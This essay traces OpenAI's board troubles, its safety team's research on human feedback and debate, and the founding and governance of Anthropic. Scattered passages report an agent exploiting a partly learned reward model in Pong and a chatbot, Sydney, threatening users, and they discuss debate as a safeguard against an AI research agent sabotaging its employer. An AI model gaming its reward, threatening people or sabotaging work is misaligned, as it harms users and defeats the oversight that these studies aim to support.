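A nonprofit's staff runs the organization from day to day. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers hired as an expert witness, told the jury that the board oversees the staff and that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is one of its most important duties. To do that, directors need accurate information and the practical ability to replace the chief executive, and OpenAI's board had trouble with both.

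The release of ChatGPT shows how poorly informed the board was. Zilis testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" because nobody had communicated with it before the release (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Toner learned of the product from screenshots on Twitter. She told the court that this did not surprise her, because she was used to the board being poorly informed (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). In 2015 Altman had planned to require the board's consent for dangerous releases. ChatGPT may not have seemed dangerous enough to fall under such a rule, but the directors could not judge that without knowing about the product.

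The first known attempt to replace Altman came while Karnofsky was still a director. Before the founders of Anthropic left OpenAI, some of them asked the board to remove Altman, without success, according to a New York Times report that Willison quotes in *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*. Karnofsky's response is not public. He would have been in a difficult position, since the senior scientist leading the effort was his wife's brother. He was also one of about eight directors, three of whom, including Altman, were OpenAI executives.

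By November 2023 the board had shrunk to six members, four of whom voted to dismiss Altman. *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four, had spent months gathering evidence against him. Toner testified that the reason was a pattern of behavior, including problems with honesty, rather than any single act. Employees and investors demanded Altman's return, and he was chief executive again five days after the vote. Toner and McCauley left the board.

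The directors had the legal right and the votes to dismiss Altman in 2023, but that was not enough, because they could not make the employees stay without him or keep investors on their side. The grant had given Open Philanthropy even less power, since Karnofsky had held only one vote.

The dismissal might still have lasted if the directors had handled it better. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had been deceptive and had created chaos among the executives. But she wanted him to stay, feared that OpenAI was about to fall apart, and pressed the board to explain the dismissal more fully. She shared many of the board's complaints, and if the directors could not persuade her, they had little chance of persuading hundreds of employees. Some defenders of the 2017 grant also note that, for a few days, forecasters on betting markets thought Altman might well stay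 out. These defenders consider the board seat a reasonable bet that failed late, and think the worst mistake was letting safety-minded directors lose their seats.

The trial did not settle who was right about Altman. When asked on the stand about accusations of dishonesty, he mostly asked for the specific testimony or said he wasn't aware of it. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, so it did not have to decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission.

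## The safety team at OpenAI, 2016–2020

Dario Amodei joined OpenAI from Google Brain in about July 2016, eight months before Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI. Wiblin (2017) interviewed him about a year after he joined, in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*. OpenAI then had about 55 employees, and its safety team consisted of Amodei and Paul Christiano, who had come from Berkeley. A third researcher was due within weeks, probably Geoffrey Irving, who joined in mid-2017 and had worked on using neural networks to prove theorems.

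Amodei said he joined OpenAI because it had talented researchers and was a good place to think about safety in the context of ongoing AI research. He said the general view there was that people have to be at the forefront of AI to work on its safety, and that a lab at the forefront is better able to build safety into the final system. He also distrusted any research that could not be checked against experiments, because he thought people fool themselves easily. That month he also told the blogger jefftk, in *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), that the most valuable safety research also helps with present-day problems and that people can do it like any other machine learning research.

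Many of Amodei's colleagues cared about long-term safety but doubted that anyone could usefully work on it yet. He hoped to change their minds with results. He refused to lower OpenAI's machine learning standards for applicants who wanted to work on safety, which helped the team's standing inside the company. It also meant that everyone on the team could have done capabilities research instead.

Christiano had a more specific plan, which he later described in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023). He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people judge its actions and then train it to take actions they rate highly. He expected problems with very capable systems, whose actions people can't evaluate and which might behave well only until nobody can stop them. But before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to rejected the idea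 because they thought human judgments cost too much. He wanted to show that the judgments were affordable so that researchers would move on to the harder problems.

### Learning from human preferences

The team's first major result came in June 2017, from a collaboration with DeepMind. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on tasks without giving them a score. The method has three parts, which run at the same time:

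1. An agent acts in a game or a simulation. Reinforcement learning adjusts it to earn more reward, but the reward comes from a second neural network, the reward model.
2. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. The person may also call it a tie or decline to compare them.
3. Ordinary supervised training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the choices people have made so far.

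The reward model gives every moment of a clip a number, $\hat{r}$. To predict which clip a person will prefer, the computer adds up the numbers in each clip and compares the totals:

$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{\sum \hat{r}_1}}{e^{\sum \hat{r}_1} + e^{\sum \hat{r}_2}}$$

If the totals are 2 and 1, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is 73%. If the person picks the second clip, training raises the numbers for what happened in it and lowers those for the first. Similarly, the gap between two players' chess ratings predicts who will win. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted chance never exceeds 95%.

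| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Backflips by a simulated one-legged robot | 900 | It flipped repeatedly and landed upright |
| Moving a simulated running robot forward on one leg | 800 | It learned this in under an hour |
| Keeping level with other cars in a driving game | About 1,300 | It mostly succeeded, but changes of background confused it |
| Eight standard simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
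| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Good on some, poor on others |

The backflip became the best-known result because nobody knew how to write a reward for it. The researchers themselves judged the clips, which took less than an hour. For most of the standard robot tasks and the Atari games, they hired contractors, who received one or two sentences of instructions and typically took three to five seconds per comparison.

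On Atari games, Christiano and colleagues compared their agents with agents trained on the real score. They also tried simulated judges that always preferred the higher-scoring clip. With these judges, the method came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on Pong and BeamRider but never matched it on Breakout or Space Invaders. Agents trained by people usually did about as well as those trained by simulated judges, or slightly worse. On Q*bert, the agent trained by people never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, training by people worked better than training on the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car.

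One failure that became important for later work occurred when simulated judges gave all their judgments at the start of training. The reward model learned only part of the goal, and the agent exploited the gap. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it kept the same volley going forever. Christiano and colleagues concluded that human judges have to keep assessing the agent's behavior as it changes.

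The experiment answered the objection about cost. An Atari run needed about five hours of human time, worth roughly $36 at the American minimum wage, and about $25 of computing. But those figures also weaken the case for doing the work in a lab, since a university group could have afforded all of it. The researchers noted that others had already tried the basic approach on simpler tasks. OpenAI and DeepMind mostly contributed skill in making deep reinforcement learning work.

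### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI agents to argue in front of a human judge, to help people evaluate work that is hard for them to check, such as a proof thousands of pages long in which they may miss a subtle error. Each agent gives an answer, and they take turns making short statements until the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Only one agent can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

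Irving and colleagues illustrated the idea by counting prime numbers. There are 168 primes below 1,000. Suppose one agent, Alice, claims there are 169, and the judge has no time to count them. Alice has to state how many are below 500 and how many are above. The true figures are 95 and 73, so at least one of hers is wrong, and her opponent, Bob, points to it. She then has to split that range the same way. After about ten rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. For numbers up to a billion, it would take only about 30 rounds.

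In general, if $H$ is the judge's verdict on a question $q$, Alice can win when

$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1$$

This means she can open with a statement $x_0$ and then answer any reply Bob makes, round after round, until the judge agrees with her. A judge who can only check a finished answer is limited to problems in the class NP. With perfect players and enough rounds, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes counting primes and playing many board games perfectly. Irving and colleagues offered this as an analogy, since real agents don't play perfectly and human judges aren't reliable algorithms.

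Language models were then too weak to debate in words, so the researchers tested the idea on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only a few pixels of each picture. Two agents saw the whole picture, and one argued for the right digit while the other argued for a wrong one. They took turns choosing pixels to reveal to the judge, and they could not alter them.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Debate, liar free to change its claim | Debate, liar commits to one digit |
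|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

People usually quote the result in the last column, but part of the gain comes from an easier question. With random pixels the judge had to choose among ten digits, whereas in these debates it only had to compare two. However, the liar could try all nine wrong digits and won if any of them worked. The column for debates in which the liar did not have to commit is the fairer comparison, because the judge again chose among all ten digits. The honest player still had a clear advantage in those debates.

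The digit agents chose their moves by search, with full access to the judge, rather than by learning to debate, and the researchers had decided in advance which agent would be honest. The experiment gives some evidence that honest players do better in this game, but it doesn't show that training would make an agent honest. Irving and colleagues worried most about human judges, who may prefer arguments for what they already believe. When they played an informal version with people arguing over whether a hidden photo showed a cat or a dog, they found it extremely difficult to lie. But they accepted that someone could believe this finding and still doubt that debate would work for hard moral questions.

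Later work has addressed some of the gaps. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) pointed out that the original theory could require the honest agent to do an impossibly long calculation, and they designed new rules under which it can win with a manageable one. Debate still isn't a finished method. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025), a paper from the British government's AI Security Institute, outlines how debate might support the argument that an AI research agent won't sabotage its employer's work. The argument requires that doing well at debate makes a system mostly honest and that the system stays honest in use. It also depends on solutions to several open problems.

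### Human feedback for language models

Christiano wanted to apply human feedback to language models from the start. In mid-2017 Alec Radford, who worked on language models at OpenAI, helped him build a prototype, but it didn't look promising enough to scale up. Irving was more convinced that language was the most important area, and in 2018 he started a larger team to work on it. The team had to build much of its own infrastructure because OpenAI was developing its language model GPT-2 at the same time.

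Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million adjustable weights. People chose the best of four continuations of a text, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning adjusted the language model. To keep it from producing strange text that happened to score well, the researchers subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original model:

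$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score for text $y$ in response to $x$, $\pi$ is the probability that the new model writes that text, $\rho$ is the probability under the original model, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. If the new model is ten times as likely as the original to write a text, the penalty is about $2.3\beta$.

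For a change of style, such as more cheerful or descriptive prose, 5,000 choices were enough for people to prefer the new model 86% of the time. Summaries were much harder. After 60,000 choices the models had become what Ziegler and colleagues called "smart copiers", which took whole sentences from the article and skipped irrelevant openings. Raters liked these summaries better than ones written by humans, but not better than the article's first three sentences. The researchers suspected that some raters had used copying as a quick sign of accuracy, which would have trained the model to copy more than the researchers wanted.

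Irving moved to DeepMind in 2019 and Christiano took over the team. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tried to fix the problem mainly by working more closely with the raters. They trained the raters, answered their questions in a shared chat room and checked their choices against the researchers' own. Raters and researchers agreed on 77% of comparisons, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other. The team also used larger models, built like GPT-3, and collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts.

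People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion weights to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Some of the advantage came from writing longer summaries, but people still preferred those of the team's 6.7-billion-weight model about 65% of the time after a correction for length. Being in a lab mattered a great deal for this project, because few universities could have trained such models in 2020 and the best publicly available models were weaker.

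### Safety and capabilities in the same hands

In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI adopted the argument for doing safety work at the forefront of AI as company policy. It stated that it had to be at the leading edge of capabilities to influence how AGI affects society, because advocacy on policy and safety would not be enough. OpenAI also promised to stop competing with another project that came close to AGI first, if that project shared its values and cared about safety.

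In February 2019 OpenAI published only a small version of its language model GPT-2, citing the risk of fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Many machine learning researchers thought the danger was exaggerated and complained that they could not check the results. The delay probably prevented little harm, but it set a precedent for considering the risk of misuse before releasing a model.

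The for-profit arm that OpenAI created in 2019 capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Microsoft's $1 billion gave OpenAI the means to train much larger models, and OpenAI now had investors who expected a return on those models.

The reasons for training larger models came partly from people in the safety group. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how a language model's error in predicting text falls as it grows. Over a very wide range the error follows a power law. In their fit, it is proportional to $N^{-0.076}$, where $N$ is the number of weights, so a model ten times as large has an error about 16% lower if it also has enough data and computing power. The improvement per step is modest, but it is predictable, and a company can plan an expensive training run around it. Four of the ten authors had also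 worked on human feedback:

| Researcher | Papers on human feedback or debate | Scaling laws paper |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | 2017, 2018, 2019, 2020 | Yes |
| Tom Brown | 2017, 2019 | Yes |
| Alec Radford | 2019, 2020 | Yes |
| Jeffrey Wu | 2019, 2020 | Yes |
| Paul Christiano | 2017, 2018, 2019, 2020 | No |
| Geoffrey Irving | 2018, 2019 | No |

Radford was a language model researcher who helped the safety team, so the overlap doesn't prove that safety staff were drawn into capabilities work. Amodei is a clearer case. In November 2017, TWIML AI's *AI Robustness and Safety with Dario Amodei* introduced him as OpenAI's team lead for safety research. He later became vice president of research. The president of the Council on Foreign Relations, introducing him at a later event, said he had helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3. GPT-3 appeared in May 2020, with more than 100 times as many weights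 as GPT-2. Brown was the first author of the GPT-3 paper and Amodei was the last.

### Did the safety team speed up AI?

In 2017, Amodei told Wiblin that he was not trying to slow AI down, and that his work might speed it up a little, though this was "probably a minor effect". That guess may have been reasonable for work on teaching a simulated robot to do backflips, but it is hard to defend for GPT-3.

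The most damaging evidence comes from people who defend the work. In a machine-made transcript on the website Coconote, apparently of a conversation among Anthropic's founders, one speaker recalls that the scaling research took place within Amodei's safety team because its members thought it was important to forecast trends in AI. According to the transcript, the whole reason for scaling up language models was that smaller ones weren't capable enough to learn from human feedback. The speakers are unnamed, so the transcript is a weak source for who did what. But if it is right, the safety team contributed to capabilities at least partly on purpose, because it wanted larger models for its own research.

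Critics also point to ChatGPT. Ryan Lowe and others adapted the method Christiano's team had developed, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and OpenAI then used it in its products. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, Christiano published his defense of the research. A commenter named Oliver replied that RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft, and he attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF.

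### Christiano's reply

Christiano argued that RLHF had not been very important commercially, because training models to imitate good examples worked nearly as well. He thought ChatGPT would have had a similar reception if it had been trained that way. He believed it succeeded because it was built for conversation and easy to use, and because the public had not noticed how good language models already were. He also thought companies would have developed RLHF once it mattered to them. By working on it early, safety researchers could find out sooner where it fails and build on it in proposals like debate, which use the same components.

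He thought his research on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. He made a "wild guess" that this work put him among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI from 2017 to 2020, though not in the top ten.

Oliver and Christiano's argument about ChatGPT became more productive when they compared numbers. Oliver put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so an extra $10 billion would be an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano accepted that this was plausible. He estimated that, overall, releasing ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks. Oliver estimated eight to 16 weeks, because he expected the new money to go more directly towards AGI and thought a race would do further harm. They still disagreed about how much of this to blame on RLHF.

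Some evidence on that last question arrived within weeks. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, insulted and threatened some of its users, and there were signs that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Oliver took this as evidence that RLHF had made the difference between a product a company could sell and one it couldn't. A defender of Christiano's view answered that Microsoft had probably just trained Sydney badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. The comparison is suggestive, but Microsoft had not disclosed enough about the training to settle the matter.

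Another commenter argued that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had achieved nothing, and if they would not have, it had done harm. Christiano replied in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that doing something sooner matters and that a harm has to be weighed against the benefits. This is a fair reply, but if a few years' head start made RLHF valuable for safety, it also made RLHF available for products sooner.

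Christiano conceded two stronger points. First, the methods meant to follow RLHF had not worked well on models of GPT-3's size, so researchers might have lost little by waiting. He had expected debate and similar techniques to start giving interesting results on one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and had underestimated the necessary size by a factor of about 100. Second, he thought the best argument against the team concerned its part in training language models, not its work on human feedback.

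I find that second concession convincing as an account of where the harm, if any, lies: it

 matches the author lists, and a predictable way to improve language models was worth more to the industry than a better way to tune them. The safety group still can't take all the credit or blame for that. Google researchers invented the transformer, the kind of network that these models use, and Radford's idea of training it on large amounts of ordinary text had nothing to do with alignment.

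### The team after 2020

Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theory, and Jan Leike came from DeepMind to lead the team. Amodei founded Anthropic that year with his sister Daniela and other former colleagues (Fortune, *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI*, 2023).

In July 2023 OpenAI gave Leike and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, a much larger project. Their Superalignment team was to work out within four years how to control AI systems far more capable than people, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by that month. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person and then use many copies of it. This extended the older idea of using AI to help people supervise AI.

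The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". He then joined Anthropic. Amodei had expected a leading lab to be better able to put safety into practice, but Leike's experience suggests that this depends on whether its leaders give safety researchers the resources they were promised.

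OpenAI still employs safety researchers, but the outsiders in its 2026 pilot fellowship do not have access to its internal systems. Such access was one of the main reasons for doing safety research in a lab.

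## The departures that created Anthropic

On 29 December 2020 OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving. By the end of May 2021 he was running a rival company, Anthropic, with $124 million and at least ten other people from OpenAI. Advocates of working inside a lab had argued that it would give safety researchers access to the most advanced models. This group already had that access at OpenAI, where several of them had built the most powerful language model yet published.

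### Who left

At a meeting earlier in December, Amodei had told his coworkers that he was leaving. Chris Olah and Jack Clark soon announced that they were leaving too, and others followed over the next two months. Anthropic incorporated on 26 January 2021 and launched publicly on 28 May. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* counted Amodei, his sister Daniela and at least nine other former employees. The table lists eleven people who moved.

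| Person | Main work at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Led the safety team, then became vice president of research; GPT-2 and GPT-3 |
| Daniela Amodei | Vice president of safety and policy |
| Chris Olah | Interpretability |
| Tom Brown | GPT-3, scaling laws, learning from human feedback |
| Jared Kaplan | Scaling laws and GPT-3, alongside a physics post at Johns Hopkins |
| Sam McCandlish | Scaling laws and GPT-3 |
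| Tom Henighan | Scaling laws and GPT-3 |
| Ben Mann | GPT-3 |
| Nicholas Joseph | Models that write computer code |
| Jack Clark | Policy |
| Amanda Askell | Policy research and GPT-3 |

The common description of these departures as the safety team walking out is only partly true. Of the eleven, only Olah clearly had technical safety research as his main job. Daniela Amodei managed safety work, and her brother Dario had moved on to directing research as a whole. Including Kaplan, McCandlish, Henighan and Brown raises the count to about five. The case for including them is that the scaling research began inside Dario Amodei's safety team, as one of Anthropic's founders seems to have recalled.

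OpenAI's GPT-3 paper had 31 authors, eight of whom are in the table. Its paper on scaling laws had ten, including five in the table. The 2020 paper on learning to summarize from human feedback had nine, and only Amodei went to Anthropic. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in the same weeks, but to found a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. Anthropic therefore started with many of the people who had scaled up OpenAI's language models but few of those who had trained the models on human judgments.

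### What each side said at the time

In a friendly announcement, OpenAI (2020) wrote that Amodei and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. Sam Altman said he looked forward to working with them. Amodei thanked Altman and told his coworkers that they all shared the goal of safe artificial general intelligence.

The same post contains a hint of disagreement. OpenAI had launched its first commercial product that year, a service that let customers use GPT-3, and it now promoted Mira Murati to oversee research, product and partnerships. Murati explained that OpenAI would learn how to deploy its models safely by putting them into products. A researcher who thought that safety work should come before products had a reason to leave. But a company and a departing executive both have reasons to be polite, so the post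 is weak evidence about how well they got on.

On the day Anthropic launched, the Financial Times published a less friendly account, *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism* (Waters and Kruppa, 2021). The article traced the split to disagreements over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft's investment, when commercial aims began to compete with research.

Anthropic's launch announcement gave no reason for the split and did not mention OpenAI by name. The founders also did not reject commerce. Anthropic (2021) planned to focus on research in the near term, but its stated goal was to build "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and then deploy them. No one questioned anyone's honesty in these statements from 2020 and 2021.

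### What the founders said later

The founders explained their reasons more fully after starting the company. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast in 2022, Daniela Amodei said they had wanted to make a focused research bet with a small group of people who shared a coherent vision of AI research and safety. In the 2023 interview that Fortune reported, Dario Amodei said two beliefs had united the group after GPT-2 and GPT-3. One was that models would keep improving with more computing power. The other was that scaling was not enough, and that someone also had to work on alignment.

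In later interviews, Dario Amodei stressed that arguing for a vision inside someone else's company is unproductive, and said it was better to take people he trusted and try the idea. NDTV summarized this explanation as a difference over vision and approach. By 2025 he was speaking more bluntly about trust. He told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that the leaders of an AI company had to be honest and sincere, because otherwise a safety researcher who worked for them was only contributing to something bad.

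These reasons fit together, but they explain different things. The belief in both scaling and safety does little to distinguish the founders from OpenAI, which was scaling up faster than anyone and also said it cared about safety. It explains the split only if the founders doubted that OpenAI's leaders really cared about safety. The argument about vision explains why the founders didn't stay and try to persuade them, and the argument about trust explains why they might have thought persuasion was hopeless. The accounts also became harsher as the two companies became competitors, so the latest ones call for some caution.

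### Reporting and sworn testimony

Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, *Empire of AI* (2025), supports both the commercial explanation and the one about trust. She reports that Amodei was surprised by how much of OpenAI's technology Altman had promised Microsoft, because the terms did not match what he had understood from Altman. His group feared that these promises would make it much harder to hold back an unsafe model. If some of them also asked the board to remove Altman, as the New York Times reported, they tried to change the company from inside, and the friendly announcement left out a serious conflict.

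Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist when Amodei left, gave a less flattering explanation. In a sworn deposition in October 2025 for Elon Musk's lawsuit, he recalled that Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research. Sutskever was not a neutral witness, since he had shared that role with Amodei, according to OpenAI's announcement. Wanting more control is also compatible with concern for safety, because someone who distrusts the leadership would want to make more of the decisions himself.

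The 2026 trial produced little direct evidence about the departures, but one story shows how Amodei treated dissent. Joshua Achiam, a safety researcher at OpenAI, testified that Musk had called him a "jackass" at a staff meeting for describing Musk's plans to rush towards general AI as reckless. According to The American Bazaar (2026), Amodei and another colleague, David Luan, later gave Achiam a trophy with a golden donkey and an inscription to never stop being a jackass for safety. The gift supports the view that Amodei cared about safety well before he left, but the quarrel was with Musk, not Altman.

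Altman told the court he believed he was honest and trustworthy (Fortune, 2026). Murati, Helen Toner and others testified against him, mostly about the years up to his dismissal in 2023. Their testimony makes the founders' complaint about trust more believable, since several people who stayed after 2020 came to share it, but it can't show what happened between Altman and Amodei in 2020.

The evidence fits a dispute over who should decide how OpenAI used its models, made worse by the Microsoft deal and by distrust of Altman. Much less evidence supports a dispute over whether to build such models at all.

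### The argument for a new lab

Anthropic's founders could have joined a university or started a nonprofit. Their first argument for starting a company instead was that safety research needs powerful models. Some problems, they said, appear only in capable systems, and some proposed solutions, such as debate, work only when the models are good enough, as Christiano's team had found.

Powerful models cost far more than charity usually provides. Anthropic raised the $124 million for "computationally-intensive research". Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long worried about AI risk, led the round, and Dustin Moskovitz of Good Ventures and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt also took part. The next round, in 2022, brought in $580 million, which Anthropic said would help it build infrastructure for large-scale safety experiments. That is more than 30 times the total Open Philanthropy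 had granted to the Berkeley center.

The founders also hoped to influence other companies. A company with one of the best models can show that safety measures are practical, and customers and governments may then expect the same measures from its rivals. Amodei later called this a "race to the top".

OpenAI's Charter had made nearly the same argument in 2018. Yet Anthropic's founders had concluded that OpenAI was not careful enough, even though it had a nonprofit board and several of the founders had held senior posts there. If commercial pressure could change OpenAI, which was founded for the good of humanity, it could also change Anthropic. The founders tried to guard against this by relying on a smaller group who trusted each other, and on rules intended to keep control of the company with the right people.

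Those rules were still in place when Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026. The filing gives one share 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Seven co-founders control that share through a company they own: the two Amodeis, Brown, Clark, Kaplan, McCandlish and Olah. Some lists count Mann as an eighth co-founder. A separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, can elect most of the board.

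All seven founders were still at Anthropic more than five years after the launch, which is good evidence that they shared a vision. The arrangement protects Anthropic from outside shareholders but offers less protection if the founders change their minds. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He thinks its trustees are better suited to ordinary corporate governance than to judging AI safety.

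### "A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment"

Anthropic's first large alignment paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), appeared in December 2021. Ten of the eleven people in the table above are among its 22 authors. The paper defined an aligned system as one that is helpful, honest and harmless, and argued that most earlier alignment work had dealt with specialized systems, tested one technique on part of the problem, or remained speculative. Language models could now attempt almost any task involving text, so researchers could try to align a general-purpose assistant directly and see where they failed.

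Anthropic's researchers trained seven language models with between 13 million and 52 billion adjustable weights. Training the largest took about $1.2 \times 10^{23}$ calculations, roughly 40% of what OpenAI had used for GPT-3.

The simplest way to turn a language model into an assistant is to put a prompt in front of every question. Anthropic's prompt was 4,600 words long and consisted of 14 invented conversations in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. The model continued in the same style. It often avoided harmful behavior too, although none of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request.

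A long prompt takes up space and computing power each time someone uses the model. Training the model on the text of the prompt would avoid this, but it has a different effect. If a model reads the numbers from 1 to 63, it expects 64 next. A model trained on that list learns that counting is common, but does not expect its next text to begin with 64. Askell and colleagues instead trained a new model to behave, without the prompt, as the old one behaved with it:

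$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

Here $C$ is the prompt, $X$ is ordinary text, and $p_0$ and $p_\theta$ are the predictions of the original and new models. The loss, $L$, measures how far apart the two sets of predictions are, and training reduces it. Askell and colleagues called this method context distillation. It worked about as well as the prompt on many tests, though people preferred the prompted version about 53% of the time.

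They also compared imitation learning, in which a model copies good answers, with preference modeling, in which it learns from pairs of answers to score the better one higher. The 2017 reward model had learned the same way from pairs of video clips.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| About 200 pairs of answers, mostly on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness | The prompt helped, and larger models benefited more |
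| Writing short computer programs | The prompt made small models worse and the two largest models better |
| Completing offensive text | Without the prompt, larger models were more offensive; with it, the improvement grew with size |
| Ranked tasks, such as choosing the better summary | Preference modeling did much better than imitation |
| Right-or-wrong tasks, such as whether a program passes its tests | The two methods did about equally well |
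| Practice on public ratings, such as votes on Stack Exchange, before training on a small dataset | It helped models with more than about a billion weights |

The difference between ranked and right-or-wrong tasks makes sense because quality comes in degrees on ranked tasks. An imitator must either learn from only the best examples or copy mediocre ones as well, while a preference model can learn from both good and mediocre examples. The result gave researchers a reason to expect human feedback to work well on tasks like writing, where there is no single correct answer.

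The tests had limits. Askell and colleagues wrote the questions themselves. They found it ironic that the models scored best on honesty, because the same models made up facts in conversation. Contractors who compared models in about 6,000 exchanges could hardly tell the 52-billion-parameter model from the 13-billion one. Askell and colleagues blamed the contractors' training and their incentive to finish quickly. If that explanation was right, people would soon need more training to judge such systems, which is the problem debate was meant to solve.

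The experiments support the claim that this kind of research needs large models. Someone who had tested the prompt only on small models would have concluded that it made them worse at programming. But the 13-billion-parameter model showed most of the interesting effects and took only a quarter as much computing as the largest model. Alignment research in 2021 needed large models, but not necessarily the best in the world, so these results are a stronger argument for a well-funded laboratory somewhat behind the front of the field than for a company at the front.

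Askell and colleagues also acknowledged that comparing how different training methods improve with model size could help people build more capable AI "without regard for safety", but argued that understanding how such systems work is essential to making them safer. Christiano had defended his work on human feedback in similar terms. Anthropic now had a commercial reason to use the paper's findings.

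### The racing objection

Critics of Anthropic say that another well-funded competitor makes everyone hurry, an objection Ben Hoffman raised to OpenAI in 2017. In their view, a new lab attracts investment, trains engineers and releases products that its rivals must respond to. The effect is greater when its staff are more talented and respected, so a company of conscientious people could do more harm than an ordinary one.

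Anthropic replies that powerful AI is coming whether or not the company takes part. It argues that if careful people stay out, less careful ones will set the standards, and safety researchers will have to study weaker systems or ask the developers of stronger ones for access. In its *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic said that it tried to avoid speeding up progress in AI capabilities.

How much Anthropic's founding added to the AI race depends on what would have happened without it. If its founders had stayed at OpenAI, they would probably have kept building larger models there, so not all of their work at Anthropic was an addition to the race. But their departure created a second organization with the knowledge to build such models, and some of the investors who later put billions of dollars into it might not have found another AI company they liked as much.

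The reply was strongest in 2021, when Anthropic was small and behind OpenAI and Google, so stopping would have done little to slow them. The reply gets weaker as Anthropic catches up, because its rivals then have to react to what it does.

### From a delayed release to a dropped promise

Anthropic had finished training the first version of its chatbot, Claude, by the summer of 2022, but did not release it because it wanted more time for safety testing and hoped to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

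Delaying Claude's release was a real sacrifice for Anthropic, since Claude might have become the product that introduced the public to chatbots. The delay also supports both sides of the argument. Anthropic behaved as a careful company should, but its restraint gave the world very little extra time, because the race began without it a few months later.

Anthropic's influence on rivals was easier to see later that year. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out levels of dangerous capability and the precautions each would require. Anthropic said it would pause if its models became more dangerous before the precautions were ready. OpenAI published a comparable framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The British government had also asked the labs for such policies before its 2023 summit, so Anthropic's example wasn't the only reason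 they published them. Still, this is probably the best example of the influence Anthropic's founders had hoped for.

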